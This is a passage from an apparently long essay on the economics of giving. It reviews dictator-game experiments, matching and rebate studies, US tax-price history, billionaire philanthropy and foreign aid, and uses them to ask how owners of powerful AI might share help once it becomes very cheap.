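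The part of that finding about selfishness is shaky. Nax and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Are elites really less fair-minded?* and found no significant difference between the classes when everyone played the standard game. The original study had used an interactive version for the elite, in which people both gave and received. A student in that version knows that the other person also has money to divide, so keeping everything looks less mean. Age may explain some of the gap in how much the groups cared about the total. In the panel of 1,002 Americans, the youngest quarter and people from the poorest households cared more about the total than others did. The result for the poorest households would be surprising if wealth caused the gap.

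Business students may be a closer match to the people who run AI companies. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) had 271 MBA students at Cornell divide $6 between two workers, one of whom had won it all on a coin flip. The students had no money of their own at stake. In one version, each dollar they took from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents, so the price of helping doubled.

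Preuss and colleagues score the result from 0, for equal shares, to 1, when the winner keeps everything. When the price of giving doubled, the MBA students' average score rose from 0.43 to 0.64, while earlier studies of Americans in general found almost no change. The students' score rose even though they took roughly the same amount from the winner at both prices, as people with e near 1 would. A score of 0.43 means taking about $1.70, and taking the same $1.70 at the higher price would raise the score to about 0.67. To keep the score steady, Americans in general must have taken more from the winner when helping became expensive, which implies an e below 1 and agrees with the larger panel.

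How people got rich may also matter. Cohn, Jessen and colleagues found that wealthy Americans redistribute less to a low-income worker than other Americans do. The gap comes mainly from people who became wealthy during their lifetime rather than being born wealthy. Most founders of AI companies would count as self-made.

### From a few dollars to a fortune

People in these experiments had little to lose. A single decision could bring someone at most $16 in Andreoni and Miller's experiment and $50 in the American panel, where each choice also had only a one in 50 chance of counting. Espín and Jorrat (2025) ran an online dictator game with 1,195 people and found that they were not significantly more or less selfish with a real £1 than with an imaginary one. When the stakes are this low, people's choices may show what they think is right more than what they would pay for.

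The money was also a gift from the experimenters, and people are less willing to share out money they believe someone has earned. In the Cornell experiment, the MBA students' average inequality score was 0.61 when the winner had done more work and 0.43 when the winner had won a coin flip. The gap was larger for Americans in general, whose scores were 0.57 and 0.29. An owner who sees a fortune as the reward for building AI may share less of it than a student shares of a windfall.

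The dictators knew that a real person would receive whatever they passed on, and that researchers would see the results, even if the researchers didn't know their names. Andreoni and Miller's students gave away 23% when it cost them a dollar to give a dollar. In two other experiments, which hid each person's choice from the experimenters as well, people gave away an average of 9% in one and 15% in the other.

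The recipient was also one person, and usually no needier than the giver. Someone who cares about hunger has no special reason to give $5 to a fellow student at Berkeley, so these games may understate how much some people would give to the poor. They also provide no evidence of how the same people would treat a million recipients.

Andreoni and Miller point out that a student who kept everything at their prices might give something at lower ones, so it is hard to tell from these choices whether anyone is perfectly selfish. For some people the price would have to be very low, since nearly a third of the Yale students kept almost everything in a game where giving someone else a dollar could cost as little as 10 cents.

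## Do real donors give more when gifts are matched or subsidised?

Unlike most players of dictator games, donors to charity usually give their own money to a cause they care about. Some charities have let economists vary the price of giving in their appeals, and governments change it for millions of people whenever they change tax rates. When the price falls, recipients usually get more, but it is much less clear that donors spend more.

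### The average of 26 papers

*Revisiting the Price Elasticity of Charitable Giving* (Clochard, Dey and colleagues, 2025; results revised July 2026) pooled 137 price elasticities from 26 papers. It used only experiments, where the researchers set the price of giving. The papers contain 28 studies, 12 in laboratories, 11 in real fundraising campaigns and five online. In 15 studies people gave away money they had just received from the experimenters, and in ten they gave their own. The researchers most often halved the price.

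| Experiments | Elasticity of the amount received | Elasticity of outlay |
|---|---|---|
| All | −1.75 | −0.09 |
| All, corrected for publication bias | −1.12 | +0.22 |
| Matches | −2.44 | about −0.4 |
| Rebates | −0.73 | about +0.4 |

The top row looks contradictory. In logarithms, a coefficient of −1.75 for the amount received would mean that donors spend considerably more when giving gets cheaper, but the amount they spent hardly changed.

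The explanation is that many of these elasticities are in simple percentages. When a paper gave no elasticity, Clochard and colleagues calculated one from the percentage changes in giving and in price. Measured that way, donors who spend the same as before have an elasticity of −2 when the price halves, like the food bank's donor, and −1.5 when it falls by a third. The average of −1.75 lies between these figures, about where it would be if donors ignored the price. The average can't be converted exactly into dollars, because Clochard and colleagues used a paper's own elasticity when it gave one, whatever the method.

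On average, recipients get more mainly because the same outlay buys more. When the price of giving halves, donors spend 4% or 5% more (an outlay elasticity of −0.09), with a margin of error from about 7% less to 16% more.

Even that may overstate how much donors respond to price. The less precise estimates tended to show stronger responses, as we would expect if researchers or journals often left weak results unpublished. Clochard and colleagues corrected for this by estimating what a perfectly precise study would find. The correction gives an outlay elasticity of +0.22, which means donors would spend about a tenth less when the price halves. It is uncertain, because the less precise studies may have differed in ways that made donors more responsive.

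The results also vary widely, and almost none of the variation is due to chance. Clochard and colleagues estimate that a new study could plausibly find an outlay elasticity from −0.88 to +0.70. Halving the price of giving might lead donors to spend 44% more in one setting and 35% less in another.

### Why a match does more than a rebate

Part of this variation arises because donors, as in Indiana, respond more to a match than to a rebate of equal value. They spend roughly a fifth more when a match halves the price of giving, and roughly a fifth less when a rebate halves it. The overall average is near zero partly because these two responses offset each other.

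Donors seem to decide how big a cheque to write and then not adjust it much for what happens afterwards. Suppose someone normally gives $50:

| | Cheque | Charity receives | Donor's outlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Dollar-for-dollar match | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| 50% rebate, same cheque | $50 | $50 | $25 |
| 50% rebate, donor doubles the cheque | $100 | $100 | $50 |

For the charity to receive as much under the rebate as under the match, the donor has to write a cheque twice as large and count on getting half of it back. Few donors do this. Clochard and colleagues found no significant difference between the two schemes in how cheque size responded to price. When cheques are similar, the charity gets more under a match because the subsidy goes to the charity rather than the donor.

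Some of the gap between matches and rebates in laboratory studies may come from the studies' design. If a student has $10 and the charity gets a dollar-for-dollar match, the charity can receive up to $20. Under a 50% rebate it can receive at most $10, because the student can't give away a refund that hasn't arrived. Higgs (2024), in *Increasing Charitable Giving Using Subsidies*, removed this limit in an experiment with Neslihan Uler. The gap shrank a lot, and the two price elasticities no longer differed significantly. The limit had affected even students who didn't want to give more than it allowed.

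Outside the laboratory, rebates are also inconvenient to collect. Adena's *How Can We Improve Tax Incentives for Charitable Giving?* describes a fundraising experiment by Eckel and Grossman in which donors had to tick a box to get either subsidy. Only 56% ticked it, and donors offered a match were twice as likely to do so as donors offered a rebate. Among those who ticked it, price elasticities were very similar under the two schemes. Adena estimates that a German who gives in January may wait 29 months for a tax refund.

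Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm explained their Indiana results by the warm glow donors get from the size of their cheque, and this could add to the gap. But if most of the gap comes from paperwork and limits on what people can give, donors may care less about the cheque itself than those results suggest. An owner of powerful AI would face neither obstacle, so matches still look like the better comparison. Their drawback is that somebody has to put up the matching money, and donors notice who it is.

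### A bigger match that added nothing

In August 2005, a liberal American charity that works on civil liberties wrote to 50,083 past donors about nominations to the Supreme Court. It left out its largest donors and those who had asked it not to write. In an experiment reported in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007), two thirds of the letters also announced that a "concerned fellow member" would match every gift with $1, $2 or $3 for each dollar, with the rate chosen at random.

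| Match offered | Price of getting the charity a dollar | Share who gave | Donors' outlay per letter | Charity received per letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| $1 per dollar | 50 cents | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| $2 per dollar | 33 cents | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| $3 per dollar | 25 cents | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Across all the match letters, donors gave 19% more of their own money per letter sent than they did without a match. The increase came from more people giving, since the average gift was $44 with a match and $46 without one.

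Once there was a match, its size made no measurable difference. Donors spent an average of 94 cents per letter sent, whether it cost them 50 cents or 25 to give the charity a dollar. Because only one person in fifty replied, the larger match could really have raised or lowered spending by up to about a quarter. Still, if people had given because the match lowered the price, more of them should have given when the price was lower still.

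Karlan and List also found that the match raised what donors themselves gave per letter by 55% in states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, but had almost no effect in other states, even though the price of giving was the same everywhere. They suggest that supporters of a liberal charity who live among conservatives may feel more strongly that they belong to a group, and so respond more when a fellow member offers to match their gifts. If so, these donors were responding to the person behind the match rather than to how much help a dollar buys.

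### What happens when everyone knows about the rich donor

People who received Karlan and List's match letters learned both that giving had become cheaper and that somebody with money thought the charity deserved support. An experiment at the Bavarian State Opera separated the effects of these two messages.

The opera house wanted money for workshops that introduce children from poor areas to opera, and a donor had already promised €60,000. In June 2006 the opera house wrote to people who had bought tickets in the past year. *Matched Fundraising* (Huck and Rasul, 2010) compared four versions of the letter, each sent to about 3,750 people. One didn't mention the promised gift. Another announced it and explained that it wouldn't cover the whole project. The other two said the donor would use the money to match other people's gifts, one at 50 cents for each euro given and the other at one euro.

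| Letter | Share who gave | Average gift | Donors' outlay per letter | Received per letter, with any match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of the €60,000 | 3.7% | €74 | €2.79 | €2.79 |
| €60,000 already promised | 3.5% | €132 | €4.62 | €4.62 |
| Match of 50 cents per euro | 4.2% | €101 | €4.19 | €6.29 |
| Match of one euro per euro | 4.2% | €92 | €3.85 | €7.70 |

News of the €60,000 gift raised the average donation from €74 to €132, though the price of giving had not changed. In another version, the opera offered to use that money as a match, so each euro the project received cost the donor 50 cents. The average donation, before matching, was then 30% smaller than when the opera simply announced the gift. Slightly more people gave, perhaps by chance, so donations per letter fell by only 17%. Counting the match, the project received two thirds more per letter. The price elasticity of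 the amount received, calculated in logarithms, was about −0.7.

The opera raised the most from its audience when it announced the gift without offering a match. Huck and Rasul conclude that a charity should still accept a match if a rich donor insists on one, because the amount the charity receives rises. Huck, Rasul and Shephard (2013), in *Comparing charitable fundraising schemes*, considered a wider range of matches and also found that simply announcing the gift raised the most from other donors.

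These results cast doubt on how much of the 19% rise in the American experiment was due to the match itself. Karlan and List compared their match with a letter that mentioned no rich donor. When Huck and Rasul made the same comparison with their own data, they got a similar elasticity. Their match seemed to work fairly well, but only because the letter offering it also told people about the €60,000. News of a rich donor may also have caused much of the American rise, which would explain why a bigger match added nothing.

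The opera comparison most relevant to AI owners is between the announced gift and the match, because if robots make meals cheaper, no respected donor will have vouched for the people who need them. With the effect of that endorsement set aside, a lower price led opera-goers to give less of their own money, though recipients received more in total.

Large donors seem especially likely to give less when gifts are matched. Adena describes a later experiment with Huck in which a match attracted additional donors, who mostly gave small sums, while large donors gave substantially less. Adena and Huck tried to prevent this by sending the matching money to a different project. A donor who has already paid for enough of one thing might then still see a reason to give. Similarly, an owner satisfied with the food supply might spend what was left on medicine, if somebody proposed it.

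Some donors react differently from the Munich opera audience. *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* reports that matching raised total giving by 37% in an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, because poor donors are far more sensitive to price. Adena thinks that simply announcing a lead gift may work better only for groups such as rich people in Western countries. The future owners of AI are much more likely to resemble the opera audience than the donors in Kyrgyzstan.

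### Food rations at half price

Donors offered a match still think in terms of money. If AI made help cheaper, its owner would more likely see a lower price for a particular thing, such as a year of food for a village. *Subsidizing unit donations* (Diederich, Eckel and colleagues, 2021) tested something close to that.

In one experiment, 558 people who had earned money from an online survey could spend it on food for malnourished children in South Sudan. A daily ration cost 50 cents, and people chose how many to buy. For some, the price stayed at 50 cents. For others, it was cut to 33 or 25 cents, with a third party paying the rest. Another group got a rebate of a third or a half. For the remaining people, the third party added a free ration for every one or two they bought.

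Discounts, matches and rebates did not differ significantly in how much people spent or how much food the children got. Matches lost their usual advantage when people chose a number of rations instead of a sum of money, which fits the idea that the advantage depends on donors settling on a sum to give. The result also suggests that a lower price would affect an AI's owner in much the same way as a match of equal value.

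Rebates persuaded more people to buy at least one ration, but those who did give gave more under matches and discounts. The price of the smallest gift may be one reason rebates attracted more buyers, but it can't be the only one. A single ration cost 25 cents after a 50% rebate, whereas anyone who wanted a match had to spend 50 cents. However, a ration also cost 25 cents with the discount, which attracted no more buyers than the match did.

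In related work, Diederich and colleagues found that the size of the unit also affected how many people gave. Asking people to buy daily rations at 50 cents attracted more donors than asking them for money, but asking them to buy weekly rations at $3.50 attracted fewer. The drop was mostly because people could no longer choose a smaller amount. How often an owner agrees to help may therefore depend on whether the request is for one clinic or a whole health service, even when both are cheap.

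The experiment differs in one way from a real fall in costs, such as when a machine halves the cost of a ration and nobody has to pay the other half. People who bought a ration for 25 cents knew that somebody else was paying the other 25, so they may have felt that they were sharing the work or making good use of an offer.

### Tax breaks for the well-off

Fundraising experiments mostly involve gifts under a few hundred dollars. Tax records cover much larger gifts, as well as changes in the price of giving that can last for years.

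In April 2010, the British government raised the top rate of income tax from 40% to 50% on income above £150,000. Taxpayers can deduct gifts to charity in full, so the cost to a top-rate taxpayer of giving a charity £1 fell from 60 pence to 50. Another change raised the effective rate to 60% on income between £100,000 and about £113,000, which cut the cost to 40 pence for people in that range. *More Giving or More Givers?* (Almunia, Guceri and colleagues, 2019) examines how people responded, using every self-assessment tax return from 2005 to 2013. These returns cover more than 11 million people, including the self-employed and anyone with a high income.

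A tax break can raise total donations by getting existing donors to give more or by attracting new ones. Almunia and colleagues estimate that the price elasticity of the amount charities receive is about −0.2 for existing donors, and that new donors add about −0.1, for a total of −0.3. Suppose a donor with this average response pays £60 for a charity to receive £100, and the price of each pound received then falls from 60p to 50p. The charity now receives about £106, but the donor pays only £53. The government's contribution rises from £40 to £53, and of that extra £13, about £6 goes to the charity and £7 stays with the donor.

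Some of the new donors may have been giving all along. Around 60% of people in a British survey said they had given money to charity within the year, but only 11% of the taxpayers in these records claimed a deduction. Almunia and colleagues estimate that, for the average person, the trouble of claiming is equivalent to losing about £47, roughly a tenth of a typical declared gift. A bigger tax break makes it worth filling in the form for a gift the taxpayer would have made anyway. When Denmark began entering gifts on people's tax returns automatically in 2008, about half of donors turned out not to have been reporting theirs. *Elasticity of Reported Donations* (2022) finds that part of the apparent response to a tax credit in New Zealand was a change in what people reported, not in what they gave, so the true response to price there must be weaker than the measured one.

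Donors may also fail to respond because they don't know what a gift will cost them. Adena describes two large experiments in Germany by Teirlinck, who found that donors misjudged the after-tax cost of a gift. They gave more when reminded of the tax break or told their own after-tax cost. But in an Italian experiment, people gave less when an appeal mentioned that gifts were deductible. An owner choosing what the machines should do next would probably have a better idea of what they would give up by helping, which is a reason to expect a stronger response than tax studies show.

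American tax studies generally find stronger responses. Huck and Rasul cite a review of 69 studies, nearly all from the United States, that found an average price elasticity of about −1.1 after leaving out extreme results. If that elasticity measures the amount charities receive, as is usual in such studies, what donors themselves spend rises very slightly as the price falls. The people in these studies are better off than most, because only taxpayers who list their deductions one by one can normally deduct gifts. About 30% of American taxpayers did so in 2015, according to figures from Almunia and colleagues. Hodge, in *Would Americans Make Charitable Donations without Tax Incentives?*, argues that the 2017 tax law and the pandemic relief act of 2020 have since made the deduction a "province of the rich".

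Donors' response also depends on how long they expect a price to last. In work by Auten, Sieg and Clotfelter, cited by Karlan and List, the elasticity of giving was between −0.79 and −1.26 for lasting changes in the tax price and between −0.40 and −0.61 for temporary ones. If AI makes help cheaper, the change will probably last, so the first range is more relevant. Near the middle of that range is −1, the elasticity at which donors spend the same amount whatever the price. Halving the price would cut their outlay by about 14% at −0.79 and raise it by about 20% at −1.26.

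## What happened when helping became very cheap for rich people and rich countries?

In 1944, an American with a very high income could give a dollar to charity at a cost of about seven cents. Matching donations and ordinary tax breaks rarely bring the cost of giving a dollar below 25 cents, so this is one of the few times real donors have faced a cost close to zero.

A dollar of help costs today's billionaires and rich countries roughly what it used to, but they have become so much richer that they would miss it less. Their record is therefore mainly evidence about the income effect, unlike the American tax record, which is mainly evidence about the price effect.

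### Seven cents on the dollar

The price fell in the 1940s because tax rates rose. At a rate of 93%, a tax-deductible dollar cost the donor only seven cents. Fack and Landais (2012), in *Charitable giving and tax policy*, used tax records going back to 1917 to work out what the richest Americans gave and what it cost them. These are the figures for the top 0.01% of taxpayers, or one in ten thousand:

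| Year | Tax on the last dollar of income | Price of getting a dollar to charity | Amount received, as a share of donors' income | Outlay, as a share of donors' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 24% | 76 cents | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| 1944 | 93% | 7 cents | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| 1954 | 90% | 10 cents | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| 1962 | 80% | 20 cents | 14.0% | 2.8% |
| 1988 | 28% | 72 cents | 3.7% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 38% | 62 cents | 5.2% | 3.2% |

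The last column is only a rough guide, because it is calculated as if every gift were cash and every dollar given saved tax at the highest rate.

Between 1929 and 1944, the price of giving fell by more than 90%. Charities received over two and a half times as large a share of these donors' income, but the donors' outlay shrank by about three quarters. In logarithms, the price elasticity of the amount received was about −0.4. Between 1929 and 1962, it was about −1, and outlay hardly changed. Donors may have needed years to adjust, but other changes in those decades could also explain the difference.

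High taxes made giving cheaper for the rich but also left them with less money, which would have discouraged them from giving. Powerful AI, by contrast, would make its owners richer as helping got cheaper.

To separate the two effects, Fack and Landais compared income groups whose tax rates changed at different times. For the top tenth of taxpayers, the price elasticity of the amount charities received was about −0.6 over the whole period, so halving the price would mean charities receive about 50% more while donors spend about 25% less. For the top 1% since 1970, the elasticity was between −0.75 and −0.9, and not clearly different from −1. Over the century, giving also rose roughly in line with after-tax income, so people who grew richer gave about the same share of it as before.

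The price of giving rose again when Congress cut top tax rates in the 1980s. Bakija (2013), in *Tax Policy and Philanthropy*, looked at people with incomes above $500,000 in 2007 dollars. In the 1970s, getting a dollar to charity cost them 44 cents on average, and they gave 8.2% of their disposable income. From 1988 to 2007 it cost them 66 cents, and they gave 5.1%. Bakija puts the elasticity of the amount charities received at −0.76 using simple percentage changes, but the same figures give about −1.2 using logarithms. What donors spent after tax savings barely changed, from 3.6% of disposable income in the first period to 3.3% in the second.

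This group's average income also grew by 70% between 1970 and 2007. Bakija suspects that people give a larger share of their income as they get richer, because in years when the top group and the next group down faced the same price of giving, the top group gave 5.5% of its income and the next group gave 3.5%. But the people in these groups may differ in ways other than income, and Fack and Landais found little sign that the share rises with income.

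### Limits that few donors reached

Donors could give at seven cents on the dollar only up to a limit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Charitable Deduction for Individuals* (2020), when Congress created the deduction in 1917, it let people deduct gifts worth up to 15% of their taxable income. Each dollar given beyond that cost the donor a full dollar. Congress raised the limit to 20% in 1952, to 30% in 1954 for gifts to churches, schools and hospitals, and to 50% in 1969 for cash gifts to most charities.

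From 1924, the limit on charitable deductions did not apply to anyone who had given away more than 90% of their taxable income in the current year and each of the previous ten. People called this the "Philadelphia nun" provision, after Mary Katherine Drexel, an heiress who became a nun and spent her inheritance on charitable work. From 1928, income tax payments counted towards the 90%, which made the test easier to pass when tax rates were high. By the time Congress abolished the provision in 1969, about 100 taxpayers were using it, most with incomes above $1 million.

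The deduction limits seem to explain little of what other donors did. In 1944, the top 0.01% gave about 10% of their income on average, though they could deduct gifts of up to 15%. According to Fack and Landais, almost nobody reached the 20% limit for gifts to private foundations before the 1969 reform. Most of the very rich could have given more at these prices but chose not to.

This counts against the expectation that a very low price will make people very generous. One possible explanation is that a tax deduction is a rebate, and donors tend to respond less to rebates than to matching donations.

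### When giving paid better than selling

For some donors the price fell below zero. Duquette (2019), in *Founders’ Fortunes and Philanthropy*, gives the price of donating shares instead of selling them as

price = 1 − t − θc

where t is the tax rate on ordinary income, c is the tax rate on capital gains, and θ is the part of the shares' value that is taxable gain. For someone who built a company from nothing, θ is close to 1.

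Suppose a founder in the 1950s paid tax of 91% on ordinary income and 25% on capital gains, and owned $100 of shares that had cost almost nothing. Selling the shares would leave the founder with $75. Donating them would reduce taxable income by $100 and save $91 in tax. The founder would be $16 better off donating, so the price of giving was −16 cents per dollar donated.

When the price of giving is below zero, even someone who doesn't care about other people should give. Duquette quotes a philanthropist who noticed that selling shares would bring in no more than donating them: "If I sold them, they went to the U.S. Government."

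Founders could also keep much of what they gave. A family that put its shares in its own foundation could keep control of the company by voting those shares, and could pay relatives to run the foundation. Duquette cites a 1982 survey in which half of the largest foundations set up between 1940 and 1969 had started with enough stock to control a firm, compared with few of those set up before 1939.

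In 1969 Congress banned deals between foundations and their insiders and made foundations pay out a minimum amount each year. In March 1970 The Tax Adviser published a complaint that no part of the tax code had suffered more from the reform than the rules on charity. The number of new foundations dropped from about 1,300 a year to fewer than 300.

Fack and Landais used the reform to estimate how much of the earlier giving was real. Having a foundation of one's own was common among the top 0.01% but not among people slightly lower on the income scale. After 1969, reported gifts by the top 0.01% fell by about 28% relative to those of the lower group. The reform barely changed the price of an honest gift, so they conclude that at least 25% to 30% of what the very rich reported had been tax avoidance or cheating. Taking 30% off the 1962 figure leaves gifts of just under 10% of income, still two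 and a half times the 1929 share.

Cheating continued after 1969. Fack and Landais cite Yermack's *Deductio ad absurdum*, which found that chief executives often gave shares to their family foundations just before the price fell sharply. Some had probably backdated the gifts to claim a larger deduction.

The tax break was also the same whether a donor paid for an opera house or for food. Bakija reports that in 2005 only about 26% of donations from people with incomes above $200,000 went to meet the needs of the poor, even counting scholarships for students from poor families. The most that the very rich gave to all causes was 14% of their income, in 1962, so a much smaller share probably reached people in need. If AI makes food and medicine cheaper but not opera houses, the poor might get a larger share of giving than they did under the tax deduction.

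### Gifts at death

A dying owner must choose between leaving money to charity and leaving it to heirs. When the top estate tax rate was 77%, from 1941 to 1976, leaving a dollar to charity cost the heirs of the largest estates only 23 cents. Yet Duquette finds that most of the postwar rise in giving came from living donors, not estates.

Later evidence shows a clearer response to the price of giving. *Estate tax avoidance and private benefit through charitable giving* (Brounstein, 2023) cites earlier studies in which people left more to charity when estate taxes were higher. Between 2001 and 2006 the top federal rate fell from 55% to 45%, so the price of leaving a dollar to charity rose from 45 cents to 55. Brounstein finds that the amount left to private foundations fell by about 2% for every 1% cut in the tax rate, which over these years amounts to a price elasticity of about −2. Gifts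 to private foundations responded seven to ten times as strongly as gifts to public charities, which raise money from many donors and mostly do the charitable work themselves.

Foundations also spent more of their money on administration, described their aims more vaguely and did more business with people connected to them. If rich families responded strongly to the price of giving, they may therefore have been trying more to keep control of their money after the owner died than to help anybody.

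### What billionaires give now

Annual giving by American households with at least $500 million has held steady at about 1.2% of their assets, according to Bridgespan (2026), which advises charities and donors. Their fortunes have grown quickly, so the amount they give has grown too. We would expect this from Fack and Landais's estimate for income.

The 1.2% is a share of wealth, so it can't be compared with the shares of income in the tax records. If a donor's fortune earns 9% a year and they give away 1.2% of it, they are giving about 13% of their return, although much of that return is never reported on a tax form.

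Giving 1.2% a year is still far too little to shrink a fortune. A Bridgespan author calculated in Financial Planning that a family would have to donate more than 11% of its wealth every year to give away half of it over 20 years, assuming its investments earn their long-run average of about 9%. At that return, a family that gives 1.2% a year would see its fortune more than quadruple over the same period.

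Many of the very rich say they want to give much more. In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett started the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very wealthy people to give away at least half their fortunes during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 people have signed it, according to *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge* (Lake, 2026).

The harshest assessment of their record comes from the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank that campaigns against inequality. In 2025 it found that only one living couple among the 57 original signatories, John and Laura Arnold, had given away half of their wealth. The wealth of the 32 original American signatories who were still billionaires had grown by about 283% since they signed, to nearly four times what it was. About 80% of the money that signatories had donated went to private foundations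 and donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account that lets a donor take the tax deduction immediately and recommend grants to charities later.

A Giving Pledge spokesperson called the report misleading because it didn't count gifts to foundations, and said the pledge had helped create new norms of generosity. It does seem unfair to treat all that money as if the donors had kept it. George Soros's foundations, by *Forbes*'s estimate, had paid out $21 billion of the $32 billion he committed. The pledge also lets people wait until they die, so a living signer who hasn't given half has not broken it. Still, these fortunes have grown much faster than their owners have given them away.

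Money can also sit in a foundation for a long time. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the typical American foundation with more than $1 billion paid out 5.1% of its assets in 2024, just above the legal minimum of 5%. Foundations earned about 12% on their investments that year. Four of the largest managers of donor-advised funds held $6.84 for every dollar they paid out in 2025. The institute that published the report wants the law to require higher payouts, so it has a reason to stress these figures, but much of what the rich have given plainly hasn't reached anyone yet.

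The institute estimates that taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar an ultra-wealthy American gives. If so, giving a dollar to charity costs some of these donors 27 cents. Ultra-wealthy Americans are also richer than ever.

Some of the delay is practical. John D. Rockefeller gave on a huge scale but struggled to find good causes as fast as Standard Oil made him money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What billionaires and their advisers say keeps them from giving more* reports that some donors have trouble seeing how they could make a difference when governments spend so much more. But rich people can give quickly if they want to. MacKenzie Scott has given away $26 billion, although her Amazon shares have risen so much that her fortune keeps growing. *Forbes* estimates that Soros, who never signed the pledge, has given away 76% of his wealth, compared with 30% for Buffett.

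More of the money may move as billionaires die. About half of America's roughly one thousand billionaires are 70 or older, according to SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy*, but their money could still go to their heirs or to foundations that last indefinitely.

### Millionaires with a hundred euros

Rich people look far more generous in *Giving behavior of millionaires*, a 2015 experiment by Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy. People with at least €1 million in the bank played a dictator game with €100. When the other person had a low income, the millionaires gave away about 70% of the money on average, instead of the usual fifth. That was more than people had given in any earlier study. The millionaires were less generous when the other person could punish an unfair offer, so fear of punishment can't explain the result.

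Giving someone a euro still cost a euro here, so the price of giving had not fallen. The gift was easy because the givers were wealthy. To someone with €1 million, €70 is less than 0.01% of their money. This is good evidence that people will help when they would hardly notice the cost.

We know less about how far that goodwill extends because, as in other dictator games, the money was a windfall and there was only one recipient. If rich people treat each request as a small separate decision, they could be very generous each time and still give away only about 1% of their wealth a year.

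### Ending extreme poverty

Ending extreme poverty has become much more affordable for rich countries. The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than about $3 a day, adjusted for local prices. By that measure, about 2.3 billion people were extremely poor in 1990, and about 800 million are now. World output has more than doubled since 1990. If the average poor person is still as far below the line as in 1990, the cost of lifting everyone above it has fallen by more than 80% as a share of world output.

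Some economists put that cost at a little under $300 billion a year, which is about 0.23% of world output and just under 0.5% of the combined income of the main donor countries. A dollar sent abroad still costs a dollar, but a fixed floor like this takes a smaller share of income as the world gets richer.

Like the billionaires, rich countries have given more as they've grown richer, but not a larger share of their income. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that keeps the official figures, puts aid at about 0.5% of donors' national income in the early 1960s, about 0.33% in 1990, about 0.22% around 2000, and 0.33% in 2024. In 1970 the United Nations set a target of 0.7%, but only four of the main donors met it in 2024.

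Aid in 2024 came to about $212 billion, roughly 70% of what ending extreme poverty would cost. But much of it had other purposes. Donor countries spent about an eighth of it looking after refugees within their own borders.

Aid then fell much further in 2025. The United States closed its aid agency, USAID, and several European governments cut their budgets too. In mid-2025, the OECD expected a drop of 9% to 17% for the year. Britain plans to cut aid from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027, partly to pay for defence. These countries could afford to keep giving but wanted the money for other things.

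One defence of the donors is that money alone doesn't end poverty. Somebody has to find the people who need it, pay them again every year and get past wars and corrupt officials. That is a good reason to doubt that $300 billion would be enough, but a weaker reason to give less, because cash often works well where it can be delivered. In a long-running trial in western Kenya, people in some villages received one or two years' income all at once and often invested it. They ended up with higher incomes and better health than people in villages where the same sum arrived in monthly payments over three years. Powerful AI might make it much easier to find and reach people, but a government at war might still block food deliveries.

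Another defence is that voters think they already give a great deal. In polls by KFF, an American health research organisation, people guess on average that about a quarter of the federal budget goes on foreign aid. The true figure has been about 1%. In a 2010 poll by WorldPublicOpinion.org, the typical American thought the share was 25% and that it ought to be 10%, which is still about ten times the actual level.

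People are vague about percentages, so we shouldn't read too much into the 10%. But when KFF's pollsters tell people the real figure, far fewer say the country spends too much. Rich countries may therefore be stingy partly because people overestimate the cost of aid, a mistake that an owner of powerful AI would be less likely to make. Politicians, though, can look up the aid budget, and they still cut it in 2025.

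Some American aid survived because members of both parties in Congress still supported it. A single owner who was feeding the world could stop without persuading anyone.

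## Can results from halved prices be stretched to a thousandfold fall?

In 1944 the richest Americans could give a dollar to charity for seven cents after the tax deduction. If powerful AI made help a thousand times cheaper, help that now costs a dollar would cost a tenth of a cent.

Halving a price ten times cuts it about a thousandfold, and most experiments on giving cover only the first halving. In the studies that Clochard and colleagues pooled, researchers usually cut the price by half, and eleven studies cut it by a third. Few experiments go below 25 cents on the dollar, which is two halvings, although the game at Yale Law School went as low as 10 cents. Even the tax rates of 1944 lowered the price of giving by fewer than four halvings.

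Clochard and colleagues found that the size of the price cut made no significant difference to the elasticity. That is mildly reassuring about the prices they covered, but the elasticity can't stay the same throughout a thousandfold fall. By their estimates, halving the price might lead donors to spend 44% more in one setting and 35% less in another. If each of ten halvings had the same effect, the first donors would end up spending 38 times their original amount, and the second about 1% of theirs. Anyone in the first group who began by giving away 3% of their money would run out at the tenth halving.

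### Three givers at a tenth of a cent

The formula economists use for dividing money between oneself and others avoids this problem, because nobody in it can spend more than they have. What matters is the elasticity of substitution. Here are three givers who each have $100 and spend $10 of it on others at full price:

| Elasticity of substitution | Price 50 cents | Price a tenth of a cent | Rise in amount received, from full price to a tenth of a cent |
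|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | spends $7.30, recipient gets $14.60 | spends 35 cents, recipient gets $350 | 35-fold |
| 1 | spends $10, recipient gets $20 | spends $10, recipient gets $10,000 | 1,000-fold |
| 1.5 | spends $13.60, recipient gets $27.20 | spends $78, recipient gets $78,000 | 7,800-fold |

At half price, the most responsive giver spends not quite twice as much as the least responsive one. At a tenth of a cent, the most responsive giver spends more than 200 times as much. All three elasticities are ordinary. The median American in the panel of 1,002 adults had an elasticity of about 0.84. Someone with that elasticity who gave $10 at full price would give about $3.50 at a tenth of a cent.

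Much smaller differences in elasticity matter too. Givers with elasticities of 0.9 and 1.1 would spend $9.40 and $10.60 at half price. Karlan and List wrote to 50,000 people and still couldn't have detected a difference that small between one match and another. But if the price fell to a tenth of a cent, the same two givers would spend $5.30 and $18.10.

Averages can hide this. Together, the three givers in the table spend $30 at full price and $31 at half price, so a researcher who looked only at the total would conclude that price hardly affects how much they spend. At a tenth of a cent they would spend $88, and one person would account for most of it.

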